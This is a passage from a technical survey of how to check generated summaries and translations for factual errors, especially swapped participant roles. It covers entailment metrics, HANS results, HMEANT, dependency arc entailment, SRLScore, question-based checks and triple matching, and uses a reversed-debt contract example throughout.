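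BERT's architecture is probably not the cause, since Denning and colleagues found attention heads in it that separate the two role assignments. McCoy and colleagues blame the training data, because MNLI contains 2,158 pairs in which the shortcut works and only 261 in which it fails. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can learn a special rule for negation and keep the shortcut.

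They then added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every part of HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. To check whether BERT had just memorized the templates, they retrained it several times, each time leaving out some kinds of pair and testing on those.

| Pair | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI only | Extra training without this kind |
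|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

BERT rejected every swap even though the extra training had included none, which is encouraging. The results on passives were less encouraging. When the extra data contained only passives that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT also rejected passives that did. When the data contained only entailing passives, BERT accepted non-entailing ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned a blanket rule about passive premises instead of working out who did what.

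For the debt sentences, the omission test uses the paraphrase "The seller is owed 40,000 dollars by the buyer" as its premise. Like the passive in the last row of the table, it entails its active counterpart. A model retrained to catch swaps could therefore reject a faithful paraphrase, unless its training data covered both kinds of passive.

A separate test covered reversed comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. With the extra training, BERT's accuracy on comparisons that do not follow rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, and contract sentences are usually long.

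### Newer models on the same test

Entailment models have improved on ordinary test pairs since BERT. According to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), the large version of DeBERTa reached 91.1% on MNLI. But BERT scored 84% while using the shortcut, so a high MNLI score doesn't rule it out, and HANS results are more useful.

In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT retrained in the ordinary way scored 9.5% on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. A method that searches the training data for shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less raised the score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Pairs with swapped roles make up only a fifth of this group, so a model could score 54% and still accept every swap.

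Small language models also struggle. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on all of HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, where guessing gives 50%. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained seven models with up to 32 billion parameters on only 32 entailment examples. The models scored 50% to 57% on HANS and 51% to 57% on PAWS. Some had hardly learned the original task from so few examples, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models could do with more training.

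Larger models do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports 82% on HANS for GPT-4o without any task-specific training, compared with 52% for BERT. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably score higher. But the 82% doesn't show how well GPT-4o handles role swaps, because they make up only one thirtieth of HANS, and missing all of them would lower the score by just 3.3 points. More direct evidence comes from Demir and Canbaz. The seven language models they tested rejected 91% of claims that replaced the right name with a wrong one from the same opinion.

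To make the roles explicit, Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning in the AMR format that Sentence Smith uses. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model reject more pairs of every kind, including those where the entailment held.

### When a true summary changes its wording

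Entailment models can also misjudge true sentences that have been reworded. The entailment check that Frias tried on reworded instructions fell almost to chance on held-out text, with an AUROC of 0.533. *MERGE* (2025) replaced single expressions in entailment test pairs and found that both entailment models and large language models often failed on the new versions.

The stress test by Mujahid and colleagues measured this on long documents. GPT-4o rewrote summaries in seven ways: paraphrasing them, simplifying them, condensing them, substituting synonyms, narrowing the vocabulary, rephrasing with negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. The table gives average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. The two SummaC metrics apply an entailment model to pairs of source and summary sentences, and MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter language model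 trained to check claims against a document.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Condensed | Simplified | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores of SummaC-Conv and AlignScore by more than a quarter, while simplifying sentences raised the scores of all three smaller metrics. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the judgment also raised them, because the metrics average over sentences and a copied sentence is fully supported. MiniCheck's scores changed much less.

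The large drops in the last column are probably not all mistakes. Mujahid and colleagues asked for negations that preserve the meaning, but an entailment model labeled 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. They argue that checking sentence by sentence makes harmless negations look like contradictions. But in their example, a statement that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics became a statement that they do not, so a metric would be right to lower its score.

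The test also contains no deliberately false summaries, so it measures only stability. A metric that gave every summary the same score would pass. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments of accuracy, but the scores look low for summaries that people wrote. SummaC-ZS gave the original summaries of science fiction stories an average of 0.13.

### Searching a long source

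The judgments average about 386 sentences, too many for most entailment models to process at once. For each summary sentence, Mujahid and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity to find the closest source sentences and added *w* neighboring sentences on each side. They scored the summary sentence against each resulting snippet, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores over the summary.

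On the judgments, widening the snippets from the single matching sentence to include two neighbors on each side raised AlignScore from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck from 0.47 to 0.60, but SummaC-ZS only from 0.36 to 0.39. MiniCheck can read about 32,000 tokens, and its 0.84 in the table above appears to be its score with the whole judgment.

In the judgments and the stories, scores also fell for summary sentences that resembled many parts of the source. These sentences tend to be general statements whose support is spread over several passages, so no single snippet contains all of it.

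Splitting the source into sentences can also weaken error detection. When Chen and Eger compared summaries with news articles, an entailment model given the whole text chose correctly on 72% of their edited examples. SummaC-ZS, which applied the same model to separate sentences, was correct on 53%.

Keeping the highest score also lets a false summary match a dissent, as it did with similarity scores in the leaking-roof case. An entailment model could avoid this by not treating a dissent as proof of what the court held. But *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an entailment model often treated reported speech and accusations as facts. In a similar case in HANS, BERT wrongly inferred 78% of the time that something happened from a statement that tourists said it did. A model like this would probably pass the false summary when comparing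 it with the dissent's sentence.

### One verdict for several relations

Even a correct entailment verdict applies only to the hypothesis as a whole. Suppose the contract says that the buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars and the seller owes the broker 2,000, and a summary reads "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars, and the broker owes the seller 2,000 dollars." An accurate model labels the summary "not entailed", but an editor can't tell from that label which debt to correct. The label would be the same if both debts were reversed, or if the only error were a wrong amount.

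Averaging over sentences hides the error. If nine sentences of a summary have an entailment probability of 0.95 and the tenth, which reverses a debt, has 0.05, the summary scores 0.86. A summary of ten accurate but freely worded sentences at 0.80 each would score lower. Reporting the lowest sentence score would expose the reversed debt, but a sentence in a contract often states several obligations, and the score wouldn't show which one is wrong.

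## Checking each relation in a generated sentence

If a generated sentence states one debt correctly and reverses another, an editor can't tell from a single entailment verdict which one is wrong. Splitting the sentence into its relations (who owes whom, and how much) and checking each one can locate the mistake. Researchers have built such checks since 2011, first for machine translation and later for summaries.

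### Scoring a translation by who did what to whom

Lo and Wu (2011), in *MEANT*, argued that a translation is useful if a reader can recover from it who did what to whom, when, where and why. In HMEANT, the manual version of their metric, annotators mark the verbs in the machine translation and a reference translation, then label the phrases that fill each verb's roles. A verb and its role fillers form a frame. The annotators pair frames whose verbs match and judge each filler correct, partly correct or wrong. If the verb is wrong, the whole frame counts as wrong.

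For a matched frame *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the number of correct fillers, *P*ᵢ the number of partly correct ones, and *M*ᵢ and *R*ᵢ the total fillers in the machine translation and in the reference. With equal weights for the verb and every role, and half credit for partly correct fillers,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{MT}}}\sum_i \frac{1 + C_i + \tfrac12 P_i}{1 + M_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{ref}}}\sum_i \frac{1 + C_i + \tfrac12 P_i}{1 + R_i},$$

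where the *N*s count the verbs in each text. The score is the F1 of the two. (Lo and Wu's own worked example comes out at 0.17, because it leaves out the credit for the matching verb. Their formula gives 0.33.)

Each debt sentence has one frame with three fillers. The swapped sentence has the right verb and amount but puts both people in the wrong roles, so precision and recall are both 2/4 and the score is 0.5. The paraphrase puts everyone in the right role and scores 1. HMEANT ranks the two sentences correctly, which none of the word-overlap scores did.

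Lo and Wu tested HMEANT on 40 Chinese newswire sentences, each translated by three systems. They compared its rankings of the translations with human judgments using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. HMEANT reached 0.43, and BLEU reached 0.20. HTER, in which trained experts edit a translation until its meaning is right and count the edits, also reached 0.43, but HMEANT's annotators needed at most 15 minutes of training and five minutes per sentence. HMEANT's 0.43 is somewhat inflated because Lo and Wu tuned the role weights on the same 40 sentences. With equal weights, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.35.

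A program can also label the roles. In *Fully Automatic Semantic MT Evaluation* (2012), Lo, Tumuluru and Wu ran a role-labeling program on both texts and compared the role fillers by word similarity. This automatic metric, MEANT, had a correlation of 0.37 on the sentences used to tune it and 0.19 on a second set, where HMEANT reached 0.27 and METEOR, a word-matching metric, reached 0.21. Lo and colleagues call METEOR's result an outlier.

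Comparing the words in each slot automatically by similarity brings back the same problem. "Buyer" and "seller" occur in similar contexts, so a word-similarity score would probably give the reversed debt partial credit even though the wrong person is in each role. Such a score can also be far too strict, and one gave "stop" and "ceased" a similarity of only 0.04.

A filler earns credit only if its role label matches the one in the reference. This rule penalizes swaps, but it also makes the score depend on correct labels. In one of Lo and colleagues' examples, a person judged "the mainland of China" a correct translation of "in mainland China", but it earned no credit because it was labeled a place in one text and an agent in the other.

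### Why HMEANT did not spread

Annotators disagreed a good deal about roles. Birch, Haddow and colleagues (2013), in *The Feasibility of HMEANT as a Human MT Evaluation Metric*, spent nearly 70 hours annotating 142 German and 72 English sentences, almost all of them twice. When annotators matched role fillers between translation and reference, the last step, their agreement was 0.44 for German and 0.60 for English, where 1 is perfect. Each earlier step had added to the disagreement.

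Annotators in both languages most often confused agent with patient, the two roles that a role swap exchanges. Birch and colleagues examined ten of these disagreements in English. Seven had a clear right answer, and three of those seven were passives. For example, one annotator marked the tea as the agent in "In the kitchen, tea is prepared for the guests". The same mistake on "The seller is owed 40,000 dollars by the buyer" would make a true paraphrase look like a role swap.

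The final scores were no more consistent. All four pairs of annotators ranked the three translation systems in different orders, and two pairs disagreed about which was best. Lo and Wu (2014), in *On the reliability and inter-annotator agreement of human semantic MT evaluation*, defended the metric, citing over 70% agreement on role labeling, and found it reliable when a program does the matching.

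Frames built only on verbs also miss much of what a sentence states. In "The buyer's debt to the seller is 40,000 dollars", the only verb is "is", and the debtor and creditor are participants of the noun "debt". In *HUME*, Birch, Abend and colleagues (2016) counted such cases in 5,324 Wikipedia sentences. Nouns with their own participants appeared in 48.7% of the sentences, and "be" as a main verb in 21.7%.

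In HUME, bilingual annotators go through the units of meaning in the source sentence and mark whether each word or phrase came through in the translation and, separately, whether its parts are still in the right relation. One of the HUME paper's examples of a bad relation is "dog bites man" as a translation of "man bites dog". The overall score is the share of good units, so the reversed sentence still scores 3/4 if the three words count as correct and the relation as bad. Annotators agreed only modestly on the relation marks, with a kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) between 0.31 and 0.58 across four languages.

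Lo eventually made role labeling optional in *YiSi* (2019), blaming the low uptake of metrics like MEANT on the extra language tools they need, whereas BLEU works for any language. YiSi compares words by their BERT vectors and can also compare roles where a labeler exists. Adding roles made almost no difference when there was a reference translation. For single sentences translated from German into English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.544 without roles and 0.543 with them. Roles helped more when YiSi compared the translation with the original, where the English-German correlation rose from 0.359 to 0.380.

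These results don't mean that roles are unimportant. The translations contained errors of every kind, and probably few were simple swaps of two participants, so a metric could miss every such swap and lose almost no correlation. The published figures for MEANT and its successors don't separate role swaps from other errors.

### Asking whether the source supports each grammatical link

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In the source debt sentence it links "buyer" to "owes" as subject, "seller" to "owes" as indirect object, "dollars" to "owes" as direct object and "40,000" to "dollars" as a number. Goyal and Durrett (2020) call each link an arc in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*. Their method, dependency arc entailment, parses the generated sentence and checks whether the source supports the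 relation each arc expresses.

The model reads the source *x* and the generated sentence *h* together, as an entailment model does. For an arc *a*, it joins the vectors of the two linked words to a vector for the label, and a small trained layer turns the result into a probability that the source supports the arc:

$$\mathbf{r}_a = [E(x;h)_{\text{head}};\ E(x;h)_{\text{child}};\ E(\text{label})], \qquad p(y \mid a; x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{r}_a).$$

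The score of the sentence is the average over its set of arcs, *d*(*h*):

$$F(h,x) = \frac{1}{|d(h)|}\sum_{a \in d(h)} F_a(a,x).$$

The swapped sentence has four arcs, not counting those for "the". A perfect model would reject two of them ("seller" as subject and "buyer" as indirect object) and accept the other two, for a score of 0.5. It would accept every arc of the paraphrase, because the parser labels "seller" as a passive subject in that sentence.

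The individual arc scores show an editor which link is wrong, but averaging them hides the error in a longer sentence. Two bad arcs out of 20 leave a score of 0.9. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfactual if even one arc is unsupported, so the lowest arc score would be the natural score for the sentence. They tried it, found it very unstable and went back to the average.

Few people can judge arcs, since they would have to know what the arc labels mean. Goyal and Durrett therefore generated their training labels from paraphrase pairs. They first assumed that a sentence supports every arc of its known paraphrase, which gave them supported arcs in varied wording. Then they had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each sentence and took the three it ranked lowest, which were the most likely to contain errors. They labeled an arc in these three versions supported if it also appeared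 in the original sentence or the known paraphrase. If it appeared in neither but did appear in the model's top-ranked version, they left it unlabeled. They labeled all remaining arcs unsupported.

This produced about 520,000 labeled arcs for training. On 100 sentence pairs that Goyal and Durrett labeled by hand, the automatic labels agreed with theirs 82% of the time. Most of the arcs wrongly labeled as supported appeared in the source, but in a different context. Such mistakes are worrying for contracts, where the same words recur across clauses.

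The main test used 373 sentences from news articles, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The table shows how often each method scored the correct summary higher.

| Method | Correct summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| QAGS (questions about the summary, answered from both texts) | 72.1% |
| Sentence-level entailment, BERT | 72.3% |
| Share of arcs also found in the source, no trained model | 74.8% |
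| Sentence-level entailment, RoBERTa | 78.3% |
| Sentence-level entailment, ELECTRA | 82.0% |
| Dependency arc entailment, ELECTRA | 83.6% |
| People | 83.9% |

The arc model leads the best sentence-level model by about six pairs out of 373, and the sentence-level model's score varied so much during training that its best version would have beaten the best arc model. The two tied at 79.0% on a similar test with 100 paraphrased sentences. The better evidence for arcs comes from models that Goyal and Durrett trained on the same sentences, some with one label per sentence and some with a label per arc. With the paraphrase data, the arc-level model scored 83.6% on the summaries and the sentence-level model scored 73.9%. With data from MNLI, they scored 78.5% and 68.8%.

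Counting shared arcs did surprisingly well here, but it would fail on the debt sentences. The swap shares two of its four arcs with the source, while the paraphrase shares only the one between "40,000" and "dollars", because "owed" differs from "owes" and the grammar has changed.

Goyal and Durrett came closer to testing role swaps than the developers of MEANT did. One of their test sets exchanges words with the same part of speech, much as PAWS does, and the arc model trained on paraphrases classified 90.2% of its arcs correctly. Many arcs in a swapped sentence are unaffected and easy to accept, so this figure isn't a detection rate for swaps. A model trained only on swapped sentences classified 98.5% of the arcs in the swap test correctly, but only 29.6% in a synonym test where it should have accepted every arc. It had mostly learned to reject new wording, as BERT learned to reject passives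 in the HANS experiments. Training on paraphrases and synonyms together gave an accuracy of 90.5% on swaps and 96.0% on synonyms.

Several kinds of error remain. The arcs carry no mark for negation or for words like "all" and "some", so the model has to infer these from context. It also can't detect omissions. "In the morning" would score highly against "In the morning, he goes jogging", since the source supports everything in it. Parser mistakes also affect the score. If the parser labels the seller in the paraphrase as an ordinary subject, the model has to judge whether the seller owes money, and a true sentence scores lower. In the summary test the source was always a single sentence, so the results don't show how well the method handles facts spread over a long contract.

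### Comparing slots in SRLScore

The metric SRLScore, introduced in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), needs no training of its own. An existing role-labeling program turns every sentence of the source and the summary into fact tuples, one for each verb. Each tuple has seven slots: agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location. "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" becomes (Mueller, none, gave, a book, Mary, yesterday, in Berlin).

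To compare a summary tuple *f*ₛ with a source tuple *f*ᵣ, the metric scores the similarity of each pair of slots and takes a weighted average over the slots that the summary tuple fills:

$$S(f_s \mid f_r) = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{sim}(f_s^i, f_r^i)}{\sum_{i} w_i}.$$

The default weights are equal. Since empty summary slots drop out of both sums, a summary that leaves out the date loses nothing. Each summary tuple keeps its best match in the source, and the final score averages these:

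$$\mathrm{SRLScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{k}\ S(t_j \mid u_k).$$

Here *m* is the number of tuples in the summary, *t*ⱼ is one of them, and *u*ₖ is a tuple from the source. The similarity of two slots can be exact match (1 or 0), ROUGE-1 precision (the share of the summary phrase's words that the source phrase contains), or the cosine between word vectors.

The debt sentences each give one tuple with four filled slots.

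| Slot | Source | Swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | the buyer | the seller | by the buyer |
| Relation | owes | owes | owed |
| Patient | 40,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars |
| Recipient | the seller | the buyer | the seller |
| **Score, exact match** | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Score, ROUGE-1 precision** | | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| **Score, ROUGE-1 precision, verbs in base form** | | 0.75 | 0.92 |

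Even with perfect role labels, the false sentence with swapped roles ties with the true paraphrase under exact match and scores higher under ROUGE-1. The swapped sentence gets half credit in two slots because "the seller" and "the buyer" share the word "the", while the paraphrase gets no credit for its verb because "owed" doesn't match "owes". Reducing both verbs to "owe" makes the paraphrase score higher, so the ranking depends on a small choice in preparing the text. Word vectors would treat "owes" and "owed" as close, but they would also treat "buyer" and "seller" as close.

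The role slots are only approximate. The labeler numbers each verb's arguments, and SRLScore treats argument 2 as the recipient because that is its most common meaning. Argument 2 is the buyer for "sell" but the seller for "buy". "The buyer bought the house from the seller" is a faithful rewording of "The seller sold the house to the buyer", but its agent and recipient slots are swapped. SRLScore with ROUGE-1 would give it only 0.46, well below the score for the example with the reversed debt.

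In its developers' tests on three sets of news summaries, SRLScore's correlation with human ratings of factual consistency was 0.67 on summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 0.43 on a second set of such summaries and 0.20 on XSUM, whose one-sentence summaries reword the articles heavily. ROUGE-1's correlations on the same sets were 0.34, 0.13 and −0.01. The best version of BARTScore, a metric based on how probable a language model finds the summary, reached 0.73, 0.35 and 0.19. None of the differences among the specialized factuality metrics was statistically significant, and two of the three sets had fewer than 240 summaries.

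Two errors the developers describe have the same causes as the debt example. SRLScore gave 0.87 to "Former England seamer James Tremlett has announced his retirement", although the player's first name is Chris, because most words in the tuple were right. Human raters gave it 0. A summary in which a chief executive "will resign" scored 0.10 against an article in which he "is to step down", and the raters gave it 1. People tend to fail a summary for one wrong fact, while SRLScore gives credit for the facts the summary gets right. The developers suspect that a stricter rule would match human ratings better, but only if the labeling is very accurate.

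SRLScore processes one sentence at a time, so it has trouble with pronouns. An optional step finds phrases that refer to the same person or thing and adds a copy of the tuple for each of them. This step raised the correlation on XSUM from 0.20 to 0.27 but lowered it on CNN from 0.67 to 0.65. It also increased the time per summary from 2.4 to 19.3 seconds.

The step can't help when a fact is spread over two sentences. Suppose a contract reads "The purchase price is 40,000 dollars. The buyer owes it to the seller." Resolving "it" gives "the purchase price", which shares no words with "40,000 dollars". The true summary "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars" then gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75, the same as the reversed sentence got against the original.

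A misattributed holding is even harder to detect. In the leaking-roof case, the dissent's sentence "A seller has a duty to warn a buyer of known defects" gives a tuple that matches the false summary perfectly, just as the majority's sentence gives one that matches the true summary. Neither judge's sentence gives a tuple that matches "the court held ...", so the two summaries tie again. The developers report no separate test of role swaps, and the news summaries they used would not have contained misattributed holdings.

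### Turning each relation into a question

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, write each relation as a short question with its answer. Their method, QASemConsistency, would turn the swapped debt into three pairs:

- Who owes something? The seller.
- What does someone owe? 40,000 dollars.
- Who does someone owe something to? The buyer.

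A person or a model then decides whether the source supports each pair. Here it supports only the second, so the sentence scores 1/3. The paraphrase yields the same questions with the right answers and scores 3/3. People can judge these pairs without knowing what semantic roles are, and the question word shows which role the pair tests.

Cattan and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and the answers of AI search engines. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.67 for the search answers to almost 0.8 for the biographies. Earlier studies had reached 0.58 when people judged whole sentences and 0.35 when they marked individual words. For 27% of the verbs and nouns that had questions, the source supported some of the pairs but not others, so a verdict on the whole sentence loses information in these cases.

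People also judged which of two summaries of the same article was more consistent with it. The difference in the share of supported pairs had a rank correlation of 0.73 with these preferences, compared with 0.11 for an older set of word-level marks, though the comparison covered only 37 pairs of summaries. In ten of the 74 summaries, the questions revealed problems where the older marks showed none, and in seven of those ten the errors were real.

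The program that generates the questions handles nouns as well as verbs, so it should find the creditor in "the buyer's debt to the seller", which HMEANT would miss. Measured against questions written by people, its F1 was 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns, and an answer counted as a match even if it only partly overlapped the human one. If the program doesn't generate a question about who is owed the money, the creditor goes unchecked.

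The small questions also lose some information that the sentence contained. Cattan and colleagues took their inspiration from a logical notation in which a sentence describes an event *e* and each role is a separate statement about it. The original debt becomes

$$\exists e\,[\text{Owing}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e, \text{buyer}) \wedge \text{Theme}(e, \text{40,000 dollars}) \wedge \text{Recipient}(e, \text{seller})].$$

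The shared *e* ties the three roles to one debt. Separate questions, each about "someone" and "something", lose that tie. Suppose the buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars and the seller owes the broker 2,000. The sentence "The buyer owes the broker 40,000 dollars" is false, but its three pairs are each true on their own, because the buyer owes something, someone owes 40,000 dollars, and someone owes the broker. Annotators see the full sentence and would probably notice the error. The entailment models that Cattan and colleagues tested received only the source and one pair at a time. SRLScore keeps the tuple together, so it would at least mark the recipient as wrong.

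### Relation checks and language-model judges

Any model that can judge whether a source supports a statement can answer the questions. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four such models that Cattan and colleagues tested. TRUE (11 billion parameters) and MiniCheck (770 million) are entailment models, and the other two are general language models prompted with the task.

| Verifier | News summaries | Biographies | Search-engine answers |
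|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| MiniCheck | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

The format of the question mattered too. Gemma's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points when a small model rewrote each pair as a plain statement, such as "John ate something". Cattan and colleagues think the question word gives the model a hint about the role. They group these results by type of text, so the table doesn't show how well any model catches swapped participants.

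The best verifier in the table is therefore a language-model judge, so the main choice is whether to ask a judge about the whole sentence or about its parts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. The models in the PARCEL test rejected most claims that used a wrong name taken from the same opinion, without a parser or list of questions. The four relation checks have no comparable figure for wrong participants. Meaning graphs helped GPT-4o on HANS but hurt it on ordinary entailment pairs, so adding explicit structure does not reliably help a strong model.

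A judge that reads the whole sentence avoids parser errors, can trace a pronoun back through the contract, and keeps the buyer, the broker and the amount together. But it doesn't automatically list the relations it has checked, and that list is valuable to an editor who has to correct the sentence or a lawyer who has to sign it.

Checking every part of a sentence also produces more false alarms. Cattan and colleagues' sentences had about six pairs each. GPT-4o would wrongly reject roughly 20% of true pairs if its mistakes fell evenly on true and false pairs. At that rate, and if the mistakes are independent, a verifier would reject at least one pair in 74% of fully correct six-pair sentences (1 − 0.8⁶). A checker that fails a sentence for a single wrong relation, as human raters do, would therefore reject most correct sentences. Lowering that rate to about 6% would require a verifier that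 wrongly rejects only 1% of true pairs.

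## Comparing relation triples and knowledge graphs

The most accurate relation checks in the previous section ask a language model to judge every part of a sentence. A program can skip those judgments by turning both the source and the generated text into relation triples, then looking up each generated triple in the source's list. An editor can then see which triples have no match. Triples that share participants form a knowledge graph, in which each person, company or amount is a node and each relation is an arrow between two nodes.

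### Extracting, normalizing and matching

A grammar parser or a language model extracts the triples from both texts. The program then normalizes them by reducing verbs to their base form, dropping articles, and replacing pronouns and abbreviations with one agreed name for each party. If $T_{\text{src}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the resulting sets, a simple score is the share of generated triples that the source also contains:

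$$\text{score} = \frac{|T_{\text{out}} \cap T_{\text{src}}|}{|T_{\text{out}}|}.$$

The table applies this to the debt sentences and one more true rewording. It leaves out the amount because a triple can hold only two participants.

| Sentence | Triple | In the source's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Source: "The buyer owes the seller 40,000 dollars" | (buyer, owe, seller) | |
| Swap: "The seller owes the buyer 40,000 dollars" | (seller, owe, buyer) | No |
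| Paraphrase: "The seller is owed 40,000 dollars by the buyer" | (buyer, owe, seller), if the extractor undoes the passive | Yes |
| "The seller is creditor of the buyer" | (seller, is creditor of, buyer) | No |

The swapped sentence fails, as it should, but so does the true sentence about the creditor. Partial credit for each matching slot would make things worse, because the swapped sentence shares its verb with the source and would score 1/3, while the creditor sentence matches no slot and would score 0.

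"Owes" and "is creditor of" are converse relations, which state the same fact from opposite ends. For a relation *r* and its converse *r*⁻¹,

$$r(x, y) \iff r^{-1}(y, x).$$

A program can handle them with a list of converses. It replaces "is creditor of" with "owe" and swaps the two parties, which turns the last triple in the table into (buyer, owe, seller). A missing entry causes a false alarm, and a wrong entry makes the program miss a role swap. Some verbs can't have a fixed entry. A landlord leases a flat to a tenant, and the tenant leases it from the landlord, so the program has to use the preposition to tell which party is which.

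A fixed list of relations avoids part of the problem. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu et al., 2022) describes a metric that Goodrich and colleagues developed in 2019. It first used open extraction, which copies the wording of each relation from the text, but the resulting triples were hard to compare, so Goodrich and colleagues switched to a classifier that picks each relation from a set list. Such a classifier could give "owes" and "is creditor of" compatible labels, but only for relations on the list, and people who write contracts freely invent new ones.

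The survey also reports how well metrics correlate with human ratings of factual consistency. On one benchmark, a metric based on open triples had a correlation of 0.16 for summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 0.00 for XSUM summaries, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 for ROUGE-1. Comparing triples was therefore no better overall than the method it was meant to replace, although these summaries contain many kinds of error and few are likely to be role swaps.

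The extractor also makes mistakes, including role swaps. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) lists "Reversed / Misplaced Roles" among the faults to check for in extracted triples. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) found subjects harder to extract faithfully than objects. Objects are often amounts or dates that a model can copy, whereas the text may refer to the subject only as "it" or leave it implicit. The same study found that exact string matching greatly overstated the errors, especially for subjects, because the extractor had correctly replaced pronouns with names.

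Because triples are extracted from both texts, an extraction error in either one can prevent a match. If an extractor gets 5% of triples wrong, independently in each text, about 10% of true statements will fail to match (1 − 0.95²).

### Why similarity shouldn't score a whole triple

Exact matching rejects correct rewordings, so developers may compare triples by similarity instead. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (2024) describes three such scores (G-BERTScore, G-BLEU and G-ROUGE). Each applies the ordinary text metric to a triple as if it were a short sentence.

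Scoring triples as strings by word overlap or averaged word vectors brings back the original fault, because it discards the roles that extraction identified. The source and swap triples become "buyer owe seller" and "seller owe buyer". They contain the same three words, so their unigram F1 is 1.00 and the cosine of their averaged word vectors is exactly 1. "Seller is creditor of buyer" preserves the source's meaning but shares only two words with it, so its unigram F1 is 0.50.

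Comparing the slots of a triple separately preserves the direction of the relation. *LegalViz* (2025), a test of turning legal text into diagrams, pairs the nodes of the two graphs by BERTScore and then compares the start node, end node and label of each edge. If it pairs "buyer" with "buyer" and "seller" with "seller", an edge with the roles swapped has no match. The pairing is less reliable when the texts use different names, such as "Orbis" in the contract and "the purchaser" in the summary. A similarity score has little basis for choosing which of two company names matches "the purchaser", and if it pairs the parties the wrong way round, the false edge matches and the true one doesn't.

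Even limited use of similarity can hide a swap. SMATCH, a standard score for comparing the meaning graphs that Sentence Smith edits, pairs the nodes of two graphs to match as many triples as possible. The debt graph has seven triples, made up of four concept labels (owe, buyer, seller and 40,000 dollars) and three role edges (debtor, creditor and amount). If SMATCH pairs each party with itself, all four labels match but only one edge does, the amount. If it pairs the source's buyer with the swap's seller and vice versa, all three edges match but only two labels do. Either way, five of the seven triples match, for a score of 0.71.

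*SMATCH++* (2023) describes a variant that uses embeddings to compare concept labels but not edges. Suppose "buyer" and "seller" have a similarity of 0.8. The crossed pairing now earns 3 for the edges and 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 for the labels, which raises the score to 6.6/7, or 0.94. The edges must still match exactly, but the search for the best pairing can meet that requirement by matching buyer to seller, which loses only 0.2 on each of those two labels.

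### The Relation Hallucination Index

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Relation Hallucination Index (RHI), a triple-based metric for news summaries. RHI extracts triples with a grammar parser and hand-written rules. For each verb except reporting verbs, it takes the subject and the direct object and reduces each to a single base-form word. It marks negated verbs, so "did not pay" becomes "not_pay". It also makes triples from nouns joined by a preposition, such as (debt, to, seller).

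The printed pseudocode accepts direct objects but not indirect ones. In the source debt sentence, "dollars" is the direct object and the seller is the indirect object, so the only triple is (buyer, owe, dollar). The swap gives (seller, owe, dollar), which doesn't match. But the program never records the creditor or the number, so "The buyer owes the broker 4,000 dollars" gives the same triple as the source and passes.

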